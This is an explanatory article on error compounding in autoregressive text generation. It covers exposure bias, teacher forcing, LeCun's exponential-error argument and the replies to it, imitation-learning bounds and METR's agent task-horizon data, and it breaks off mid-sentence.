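# Error compounding in autoregressive text generation

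## How a language model generates text from its own output

Error compounding occurs when a mistake in machine-generated text makes later mistakes in that text more likely or larger. It can arise because language models generate text autoregressively, meaning that the model predicts one small unit of text, software appends it to the text so far, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Any mistake therefore becomes part of the input for later predictions. Researchers raised this concern before today's chatbots existed. Developers have since changed how they train models, and some versions of the argument depend on an assumption about training that is no longer true of many current systems.

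### Tokens and the generation loop

A language model predicts tokens. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) defines a token as a discrete piece of text, typically a word, part of a word or a single character, and gives "un", "der" and "stand" as possible separate tokens. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

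A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.03 comes up in about three draws out of a hundred. Many systems compromise by discarding improbable tokens before the draw, because one odd token can make the text after it progressively worse. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an overview from the period of OpenAI's GPT-2 model, describes two such methods, top-k and nucleus sampling. The loop runs until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) already used such a token in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

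Suppose a user enters "The train left at nine and took two hours, so it reached Leeds at". The table shows three iterations of the loop, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Text the model reads | Some next-token probabilities | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | … so it reached Leeds at | eleven 0.95, ten 0.03, noon 0.01 | ten |
| 2 | … so it reached Leeds at ten | full stop 0.55, comma 0.35 | comma |
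| 3 | … so it reached Leeds at ten, | and 0.25, two 0.20, just 0.15 | two |

The model assigned the right answer a high probability at step 1, but the wrong token, "ten", was sampled. By step 3 the text is heading for "two hours before noon", which would be true of a train that arrives at ten, so the third token is a sensible continuation of a false text. The loop never returns to step 1. As Bengio and colleagues put it, later samples can have no influence on earlier ones. The model can write a correction further on, but "ten" stays in the text.

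The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given". For the three tokens in the table, given the user's words, the product is 0.03 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0021.

This factorisation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over texts. It follows, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, that if a model's next-token probabilities exactly matched those of real text, running the loop would produce texts with exactly the frequencies of real text. Feeding output back as input therefore compounds errors only if the model's predictions are imperfect. How much damage the errors do depends on how the model behaves after one enters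 the text.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Suppose that after the words "The train", human writers continue with "left" half the time and with "was" and "stopped" a quarter of the time each, while a model gives "left" and "was" a probability of 1/4 each and "stopped" a probability of 1/2. The surprise of a token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits.

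Log loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token of real text. Here it is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the log loss in bits. The perplexity here is about 3.4, the same as for a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution as the average surprise of tokens drawn from it. The human distribution has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, and no model can have a lower log loss at this position. The model's distribution also has an entropy of 1.5 bits even though it favours the wrong token, so entropy per step measures how unsure a model is but not whether it is right.

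The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the log loss minus the human entropy, 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 bits. It measures the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities to predict human text. The reverse KL divergence averages over the model's text instead. For a "student" model that learns from a "teacher" model, *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes it as the average of log(student probability / teacher probability) over the student's own text. This form heavily penalises the student for producing text to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly penalises it for leaving out text to which the teacher gives high probability.

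For compounding, it matters whether the difference between a model and human writers is averaged over human text or over the model's own text. Suppose a model gives 1 per cent probability to a token that human writers would use at that point once in a million times, and gives all other tokens the right relative proportions. The difference is about 0.014 bits averaged over human text and about 0.12 bits, roughly eight times as much, averaged over the model's own text. A model can therefore have a good log loss on human writing and still, about once in every hundred draws at positions like this one, generate a token that people would almost never use there. Deviation is the general term for how far the distribution of generated text lies from that of the text the model learned to imitate.

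### Teacher forcing

A language model is normally trained to lower its log loss on existing text. At each position, the model reads the correct earlier tokens and predicts the next one, and training adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. This is called teacher forcing, a term that *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989.

Suppose the training text reads "so it reached Leeds at eleven, an hour before noon". After "at", the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.03 and incurs a small penalty for it. Its next input is still "eleven", the word in the training text, so it predicts the comma from a correct sentence. The sentence with "ten" never becomes an input, so training never scores what the model would write after its own mistake. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using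 the reinforcement learning term "state" for the text so far, and says that training on externally supplied text may not directly correct errors that arise only in states the model itself produces.

A model can learn something about how flawed text continues, because the human writing it trains on contains slips, typing errors and corrections. It also generalises to inputs it has never seen. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this by giving a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, four kinds of opening text, each 100 tokens long: real passages, the model's own samples, real passages with the words shuffled, and random words. The model still produced fairly good samples from the shuffled passages. The comparison was qualitative, but it is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar input immediately ruins generation.

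Teacher forcing has a separate weakness that people easily confuse with compounding. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to find a route in a graph with several arms leading from a centre, only one of which ends at the goal. Since training reveals the correct earlier nodes, a model can predict most of the route by following the arm it is on, and it never learns to choose the arm. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs from the same distribution they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. They failed at the first decision, before any errors could accumulate.

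### Where the worry came from

Before 2015, researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying demonstrations, had noticed that a few early mistakes could lead a learner into situations absent from its demonstrations. Later work identified the same problem in text generation with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a running internal state. Bengio and colleagues warned that such a network could quickly amplify early mistakes, because they might put it in a part of its state space that it had never seen in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly chooses at each training position whether the network reads the true previous token or one of its own, and uses the network's own tokens more often as training goes on.

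On an image-captioning task, this raised the score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and the score on CIDEr, a similar measure, from 89.5 to 92.1. When the team used random words as the substitute tokens in a control, the scores still rose by 0.4 points on BLEU-4 and 1.4 on CIDEr. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice with noisy input of any kind, and the rest from practice with the network's own errors.

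A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave this mismatch the name "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A model trained only on text from the data must continue its own text when used, and its errors "will quickly accumulate". They also found a fault in scheduled sampling. If the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target is still the fifth word of the true sentence, so the model learns to write "walk" twice. Their own method let the model write whole sequences and rewarded it for the quality of the result.

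Lamb and colleagues compared a network's internal states during generation with its states during teacher forcing. In a model of vocal sound, the two sets of states occupied different regions by step 500, at least in a two-dimensional projection, which is a rough guide to true distances. Their training method, professor forcing, pushes the two sets together, and it cut the distance between the centres of the regions by 40 per cent. However, it did not improve prediction on word-level newspaper text.

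The early evidence that a mismatch exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that its effect is large. Developers still begin with teacher forcing, but many now add reinforcement learning on text that the model has generated. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled sixteen answers to each question and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, so the updates acted on passages that contained the model's own mistakes. In a related method, on-policy distillation, a teacher model supplies targets on text that a student model wrote. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it. Models that were never trained on their own text are thus no longer typical. The mismatch persists where developers skip such training. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*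 (2026) reports exposure bias in a reasoning model that learned from a teacher's long answers by teacher forcing alone.

### Model collapse is a different process

Model collapse also involves models that consume machine-written text, but as training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare content disappears first. The models later converge on a narrow distribution that bears little resemblance to the original.

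Researchers demonstrated model collapse with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained the model further on a standard text collection, used it to generate an artificial collection of the same size, trained the next generation on that and repeated the cycle. Perplexity on the original test text rose over the generations, but performance declined only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it.

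Model collapse happens over several rounds of training and changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Compounding within one text changes only the text the model is working from, so a new conversation starts without the earlier errors. Ott calls this decline within a text "context collapse" and illustrates it with a small DeepSeek-R1 model that he asked to calculate the profit on a renovated house. The model began with sensible reasoning, reread the question, and ended in strings of words about dice, surveys and tables. A single transcript can't show how often this happens or whether an identifiable early error caused it.

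### Three claims about the loop

*Accumulation* is the claim that small errors add up until the text deteriorates. People use the term for two situations. In the first, every step carries the same risk of error, so a longer text is more likely to contain one. In the second, an error makes later errors more likely, which is compounding in the strict sense.

*Registering and reinforcing* is the claim that a model's internal computation may detect deterioration in the text and that the model then continues in the same way. Language models are trained to predict text, and in human writing one careless paragraph tends to follow another, so an accurate predictor given careless text should predict more of it. On this view, better prediction would not necessarily prevent decline.

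The same feedback might also apply to agency, the degree to which the process producing the text pursues goals across many steps and chooses words or actions for their effects. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Mikhail Samin conjectured that if text that shows some agency makes the model predict a more agentic continuation, agency might strengthen as the text grows.

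## The argument that correctness falls exponentially with length

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, first presented the best-known version of the claim that errors accumulate in March 2023, at a New York University debate titled *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He repeated it in later lectures. The algebra takes one line, and most of the dispute is about what must be true of a model for the algebra to apply.

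### LeCun's formula

LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a set of slides for a Harvard lecture, shows all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The argument uses the independent-error formula. If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 per cent. The chance of a correct answer halves every 69 tokens. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

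LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but any fixed e above zero takes the chance of a correct answer towards zero as the answer grows. He also doubts that training could remove e altogether, because the number of possible texts multiplies with every token and no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of the texts a model might have to continue. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he called this a struggle against the "curse of dimensionality". He said developers could collect good answers to perhaps 80 per cent of the questions people ask, but an enormous set of other prompts would remain.

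LeCun has since been more explicit that the argument assumes errors are independent. He told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 included the words "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula, though his conclusion had not changed.

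By 2026 LeCun relied mainly on other arguments. The formula does not appear in the text of *World Models* (2026), his slides for an April lecture at Brown University. He told the audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In the slides, he objects that agents built on language models choose actions without predicting their effects, and that token prediction fails on continuous, noisy data such as video. He had made the point about continuous data in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which The Decoder covered, and he repeated it at a 2026 industry summit, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

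LeCun's proposed replacement, a "world model", also takes its own output as input. It is a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and his slides describe applying it "auto-regressively" to abstract representations of a situation. He expects detailed predictions to become inaccurate over long stretches, so he adds higher levels that predict further ahead in less detail. So on his own view, feeding predictions back into a model can't be a fatal flaw by itself. The harm depends on how large the errors are and what happens to them in later steps.

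### When the error rate is not constant

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: every position has the same risk of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Miranda considers the algebra sound but thinks the assumptions need testing.

Some of the argument survives without the first two. For any process whatever, the probability that n tokens are all correct is

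P(all correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_n)

where e_t is the chance of an error at step t given that every earlier token was correct. If e_t always stays above some positive level, this product still falls at least exponentially. If e_t shrinks as the text grows, the product can fall far more slowly. Suppose that e_t is 1 per cent divided by t, so that the risk is 1 per cent at the first token and 0.01 per cent at the hundredth. A text of 1,000 tokens is then entirely correct about 93 per cent of the time.

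There is some reason to expect a falling risk, since earlier text often narrows down what can come next. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build on this idea. They propose that serious errors occur at a small number of "key tokens", such as a fact or a logical step, while the rest of the text follows almost automatically. With k key tokens in a text of n tokens, their formula is

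P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate elsewhere. Suppose that 9 per cent of tokens are key tokens, that each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the other tokens never fail. A text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and is correct 40 per cent of the time, against 0.004 per cent under LeCun's formula with e = 1 per cent.

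However, most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors. The average error rate in the example is only 0.09 per cent per token. If a model had an overall error rate of 1 per cent per token and all the errors fell on the 90 key tokens, each key token would be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. The whole text would then be correct about 0.0025 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if the errors were spread evenly. As long as key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the probability that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially with length.

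Correctness therefore avoids exponential decline only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it grew as the square root of length, a text of 10,000 tokens would have 100 key tokens and a 37 per cent chance of being correct at e_key = 1 per cent. If it stopped growing, reliability would level off, provided that errors on the ordinary tokens also died away. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this slower growth rather than measure it, reasoning that even a book draws on a limited number of critical facts. That is plausible for an essay that returns to the same few points, but much less so for a long calculation or a set of accounts, where every line adds new figures that have to be right.

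Their evidence on where errors fall is also indirect. They ran no experiments, and the 9 per cent comes from a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues on perplexity in long texts. It is the share of tokens that a model predicts markedly better when it can see distant context. A token can depend on distant context and still be easy to get right, so this share does not measure where models go wrong. Fang's paper does support the more modest idea that some tokens matter more than others. Perplexity on the context-dependent tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on long-context tests, while perplexity on the remaining tokens had almost no relation to them. The wider range of 5 to 10 per cent draws on separate work in which changing a few well-chosen words could flip a model's decision. Several entries in the reference list have placeholder numbers that do not lead to a source, which makes parts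 of the synthesis hard to check.

### When errors are not independent

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the share of 100-token texts that are free of errors can be anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on how the errors are distributed. It is 99 per cent if all the errors fall in one text out of every hundred and every token in that text is wrong, and zero if every text contains exactly one error. The figure of 37 per cent comes from assuming that errors are independent, which rules out both patterns.

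Real errors probably lie towards the first pattern, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per token, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but 53 per cent of 100-token answers are free of errors, compared with 37 per cent if every question had the average rate. At 1,000 tokens the figures are 18 per cent and 0.004 per cent. Nearly all the error-free answers at that length are to easy questions. Putting the average error rate into the formula would therefore underestimate the model's success rate at 1,000 tokens by a factor of more than 4,000.

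Errors within a single text can also be related, because one mistake leads to another. This is compounding in the strict sense, and the independent-error formula leaves it out. If the chance of a first mistake stays at 1 per cent per token, what happens after that mistake affects how bad the imperfect texts are, but not how many texts are perfect. LeCun's formula can therefore be right about the share of perfect texts even if errors never compound, but it can't show how fast a flawed text gets worse.

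Arbuzov and colleagues base another argument against independence on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which a language model answered each question several times and its most common answer was taken. This voting raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Arbuzov and colleagues hold that the gain would be impossible if errors were independent, because several attempts would produce several failures. But voting can work even when every attempt follows the independent-error formula exactly. If each attempt succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the wrong attempts scatter over many different answers, the correct answer will usually be the most common one.

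### When the model can recover

The premise that errors are permanent makes the largest difference. A two-state model shows why. At each step, text that is on track has a 1 per cent chance of going off track, and text that is off track has a 20 per cent chance of returning.

In the long run, departures from the track and returns to it must balance. If q is the share of steps that are off track, then 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.20 × q, so q = 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8 per cent. A text that starts on track has a 4.3 per cent chance of being off track after ten steps, and the chance stays below 4.8 per cent however long the text runs. Each spell off track lasts five steps on average.

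The text therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of being on track after 1,000 steps, but the chance that it was on track at every step is still 0.99^1000, or 0.004 per cent. The first figure matters to someone who needs the conclusion of a long piece of reasoning to be right, and the second to someone who needs every line to be right.

Exponential decline returns even if recovery fails only occasionally. Suppose that one error in twenty cannot be repaired, for example because an agent has deleted a file that it needed. Fatal errors then occur at about 0.05 per cent per step, and the chance of avoiding them halves roughly every 1,400 steps, compared with every 69 steps if no errors could be repaired.

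Miranda proposes using a two-state chain of this kind to test LeCun's argument. The test would measure how success falls with length in a system that includes a verifier, a program that checks each step, such as the type-checker of a language for formal proofs. When the verifier rejects a step, the system can back up and try again. If the chain fits the resulting curve better than (1 − e)^n, Miranda argues, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, rather than between autoregressive models and another architecture. Miranda reports no data from this test. How often language models recover without a verifier is a separate empirical question, and the answer varies with the model and the kind of error.

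### What counts as an error

The formula also needs a definition of a correct answer. If a user asks when the train from London reached Leeds, "eleven", "11 a.m." and "an hour before noon" may all be acceptable, although their tokens differ. So e has to be the chance of leaving the set of acceptable answers, which is usually much smaller than the chance of departing from any one reference text.

It is harder to decide when an unfinished text has left the set of correct answers. If the right time is eleven, "It reached Leeds at ten" is false, but "It reached Leeds at ten, no, eleven" gives the right time. If the user accepts corrected answers, the text was still in LeCun's tree of correct answers after the word "ten", because it could still be continued to a correct answer. Almost any opening can lead to an acceptable ending if the writer can retract earlier statements.

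The argument therefore depends largely on how a correct answer is defined. If one false token spoils an answer, errors are permanent by definition, and the probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of the step probabilities. Code that runs as soon as it is written comes close to this case, as does a chess move that a player can't retract. If only the conclusion has to be right, e becomes the chance of making a mistake that the model doesn't later correct, and counting wrong tokens doesn't measure that chance.

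### The LessWrong exchange of 2023

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* (2023) collects a LessWrong debate that explored these points soon after LeCun made his claim. A user named Razied had defended LeCun with an example from chess. A chatbot analyzing a game writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not make this kind of mistake, so the text no longer resembles anything in the training data. The model treats the false statement as true, its next moves make even less sense, and the text drifts further from that data. Razied thought that fixing this would require an enormous collection of model errors followed by human corrections, and doubted that anyone would ever produce one.

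When others challenged the independent-error formula, Razied offered a version that does not use it. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the distribution of the model's text, and treat each as a simple process with a steady entropy per token, H(p) or H(q). A long human text of n tokens typically has a probability of about 2^(−n H(p)) under p, with entropy in bits. A long text by the model typically has a probability under p of about 2^(−n (KL(q‖p) + H(q))), where KL(q‖p) is the reverse KL divergence, the one that averages over the model's own text. The ratio of the second probability to the first is

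2^(−nτ), where τ = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

If τ is positive, the model's text becomes exponentially less probable than human text as it gets longer. Razied concluded that a model writing at length must do so without relevant training examples.

The main reply was that an improbable text need not be a bad one. In the earlier example of "The train", the model writes "stopped" twice as often as human writers do and "left" half as often, which gives a τ of 0.25 bits. After 100 choices of this kind, the model's text is typically about 33 million times less probable than a typical human text. Yet every choice is an ordinary English word that people also use in that place, and the model errs only in how often it uses each one.

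Razied also argued that τ must be positive because a real model's text always has more entropy than human text. This fails for common ways of choosing tokens. With greedy decoding, a model that rates "left" as the most likely word will write it every time, so its text has zero entropy. Human writers choose "left" half the time, so the reverse KL divergence is 1 bit and τ is 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The output is more probable under the human distribution than typical human writing, but more monotonous. Probability under the human distribution is therefore a poor guide to quality, whether it is high or low. The reply suggested looking instead at whether the model continues well from the text in front of it, which is close to asking how fast deviation grows at each step.

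The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2023) objected more bluntly, in a comment dismissing LeCun's claim and a tweet from the same period. Gwern pointed to "inner monologue", the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. During such a monologue, a model may reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance that its current answer is wrong rises and then falls, so error does not always increase with length. Gwern allowed that generated text might diverge for some other reason, but held that LeCun's reason was false.

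If only the final answer counts, this is a good objection to the premise that errors are permanent. It doesn't refute the claim that a long text is unlikely to be correct in every token, because a monologue that corrects a mistake still contains the mistake. It also doesn't show how often corrections succeed. Arbuzov and colleagues later wrote that Gwern had shown this in "experiments", but the source they cite is the forum discussion.

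Razied accepted that the objection defeated the claim about factual errors and kept the one about improbable text, but over the following days became less convinced that language models were doomed. Razied thought models might stay grammatical at any length, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by normal writing, and a model can learn from these to continue normally after a slip, but expected the most trouble in fields where people think in private and publish only the finished result, such as scientific papers. Razied also tried chess again with GPT-4, a stronger model than the one in the original example. It played legal, decent moves until about thirty moves into the game, then lost track of the pieces and suggested three illegal moves. One game is weak evidence, but it fits both sides of the debate, because the better model lasted longer and still did not recover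 after losing track of the position.

### A proof that assumes errors are permanent

Three years later, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derived an exponential limit without assuming that all errors are equally likely or independent. The setting has a reference answer, a measure of distance between texts, and a tolerance. An output is acceptable if its distance from the reference is within the tolerance. Suppose that at every step, as long as the output is still acceptable, there is at least a probability ε of producing a token bad enough to break the tolerance by itself. Then the probability that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most

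γ × e^(−εL)

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the extra harm from earlier, smaller errors. With ε = 0.1 per cent and γ = 1, no more than 37 per cent of outputs of 1,000 tokens can be acceptable.

The distance measure must satisfy a condition that Majumdar calls monotonicity, which means that adding tokens to two texts can never bring them closer together. Majumdar explains that this condition is meant to keep later tokens from undoing an earlier error. Under it, "ten, no, eleven" is at least as far from the truth as "ten". A measure based only on the final answer breaks the condition, because a correction brings the text closer to the reference. The proof extends LeCun's result to errors that are not equally likely at every token or independent of one another, but it assumes the premise that Gwern disputed. It also requires the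 risk of a fatal token to stay above ε at every token, so it does not rule out the slower decline that occurs when the risk shrinks.

Majumdar also argues that code suffers less from this decline than poetry, because a program's tokens depend mostly on their neighbours, whereas a rhyme or a change of tone can affect a whole poem. The supporting result is weaker than this claim, since it guarantees only that γ for code falls no faster than some exponential. Majumdar also notes that the accumulated harm can't exceed L, which implies a guarantee of the same form for every kind of text. The supporting data measure how strongly the first 32 tokens of benchmark answers depend on one another, and do not record any model errors.

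Majumdar also considers an ideal checker that can inspect the text so far and replace a faulty part with a correct one, and shows that it can only reduce the harm from earlier errors. This agrees with Miranda's view of verifiers. The monotonicity condition doesn't apply to the checker because it can replace tokens, which ordinary generation can't do. Majumdar expects the checker to work well for code, where a program can test syntax as the text is written, and badly for poetry, where the quality of a line may depend on lines not yet written.

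### How far a small gain in accuracy goes

The independent-error formula can also be solved for length. Let p be the probability that a step succeeds, so that p = 1 − e, and let s be the overall success rate that a user requires. Since p^n = s, the longest task that meets the requirement has

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. This is the horizon length. The table gives it for three levels of step accuracy.

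| Step accuracy | Success over 1,000 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task a model can manage ten times longer. Razied wrote that halving the error rate "merely" doubles the length of coherent text, but each further halving doubles it again. So the formula that LeCun uses to show that a given model must fail at some length also allows that length to grow rapidly from one model to the next. But users who need high reliability are limited to much shorter tasks. With 99.9 per cent accuracy at each step, a model can manage only ten steps if the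 whole task has to succeed 99 times out of 100.

### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same mathematics to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), for which the evaluation organisation METR timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often agents completed them. The length of a task is the number of minutes a person needs for it, rather than a number of tokens.

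Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted the results fairly well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate would halve again with every further half-life. He suggested that this happens because longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and failing any one means failing the task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

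If the failure rate is constant, then for any agent the horizon at 80 per cent success should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the horizon at 50 per cent. METR published both horizons for several models on its original set of tasks between March and December 2025, so this prediction can be checked.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
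| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

All three ratios are below 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the published figure. The model fails on short tasks more often than its half-life implies. However, its 50 per cent horizon is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty, because the task set contained too few long tasks to estimate it precisely.

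The comparison also depends on how METR calculates the horizons. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length and takes both horizons from that curve, rather than directly from the success rates at each length. The ratio between the horizons depends only on how steep the curve is. A constant failure rate produces a curve of a different shape, so even if the two curves agree at 80 and 50 per cent, they differ on longer tasks. At four times the 50 per cent horizon, a constant failure rate implies 6 per cent success, whereas the matching logistic curve gives about 15 per cent. A ratio near 0.32 would therefore not have confirmed Ord's model, and comparing the model with the raw success rates would be a better test.

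Mixing easy and hard tasks can also lower the ratio. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 320 minutes on the other half, with an exactly constant failure rate within each group. Over the whole set, its 50 per cent horizon is about 60 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy group. Any mixture of half-lives lowers the ratio. METR's figures are therefore evidence against a single half-life for each model across all its tasks, but not against a constant failure rate within one kind of task. To test the latter, researchers would need to run the same agent many times on tasks of one kind at several lengths.

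## How fast deviations grow when a model reads its own output

People use the phrase "exponential deterioration" for two different claims. The first is that the chance of a text containing no errors shrinks exponentially with length, as the independent-error formula implies. The second is that each departure from normal writing leads to a larger one, so deviation grows exponentially. Either can be true without the other. For example, a model that always resumes normal writing after an error will still make at least one error in most long texts, but its thousandth token is as likely to be right as its first.

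### A simple model of growth

A recursion makes the claim about growing deviation precise. Let d(t) be the deviation after t tokens, on a scale where 0 means that generated text has the same distribution as the text the model learned to imitate. Then

d(t+1) = (1 + g) × d(t) + b

Here b is the deviation that the model adds at each step even when the text so far is normal, and g determines whether existing deviation grows (g > 0), persists (g = 0) or fades (g < 0). The table starts from d = 0 and uses b = 0.001.

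| g | d after 100 steps | d after 200 steps | Steps until d reaches 1 | The same, with b halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | about 2.6 | about 346 | 81 | 95 |
| −0.05 | about 0.02 | 0.02 | never | never |

When g is negative, deviation levels off at b divided by the size of g, which is 0.02 here. When g is positive, better predictions help little. Halving the error that the model adds at each step doubles the usable length when g is zero, but adds only 14 steps when g is 0.05. The independent-error formula, which predicts that halving the error rate doubles the length, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a text in which earlier errors cause later ones.

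The recursion is an illustration, not a fitted model. The deviation of a real text is not a single number, and g may differ between a spelling mistake and a false premise, or change as the text grows. Many measures of deviation, such as the share of wrong tokens, also have a maximum, so they cannot grow exponentially forever. The sign of g has to be measured. Theory can only put an upper limit on the damage under given assumptions, and most of that theory comes from imitation learning.

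### A learner that leaves the demonstrated path

In imitation learning, a learner uses an expert's demonstrations to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats text generation as a special case of imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is the source of the training text. Teacher forcing corresponds to plain imitation, in which the learner trains only on states that the expert reached.

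Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that plain imitation can have a cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε per step, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The square arises because a longer sequence gives the learner both more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong after it. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrated path. After one mistake, it is in a state that no demonstration covered and it never returns, so every remaining step is wrong. Each wrong step has a cost of 1, and the expert's cost is zero. If Tε is small, the first mistake is about equally likely to come at any of the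 T steps, so on average it leads to about T/2 wrong steps. The probability of making a mistake at all is about Tε, so the expected cost is roughly T²ε/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the exact expected number of wrong steps is 4.9 for a learner that never returns to the path after a mistake, compared with 0.1 for one that returns immediately. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the first figure to 18.8, nearly four times as many. This quadratic growth can't continue indefinitely, because a task of T steps can't contain more than T wrong ones. Once T is greater than 1/ε, here 1,000 steps, the theorem's bound is greater than T and no longer rules anything out.

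This is far slower than exponential growth in deviation. The probability that the learner is off the path rises by slightly less than ε at each step, so the example corresponds to a g just below zero. The total is quadratic only because it sums a probability that rises linearly. Since the loss at each step is at most 1, the theorem's total also doesn't reflect whether a text that is already off course keeps getting worse.

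Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report that Kääriäinen had found the same growth in sequence prediction in 2006. In Kääriäinen's example, the expected number of mistakes over T outputs is

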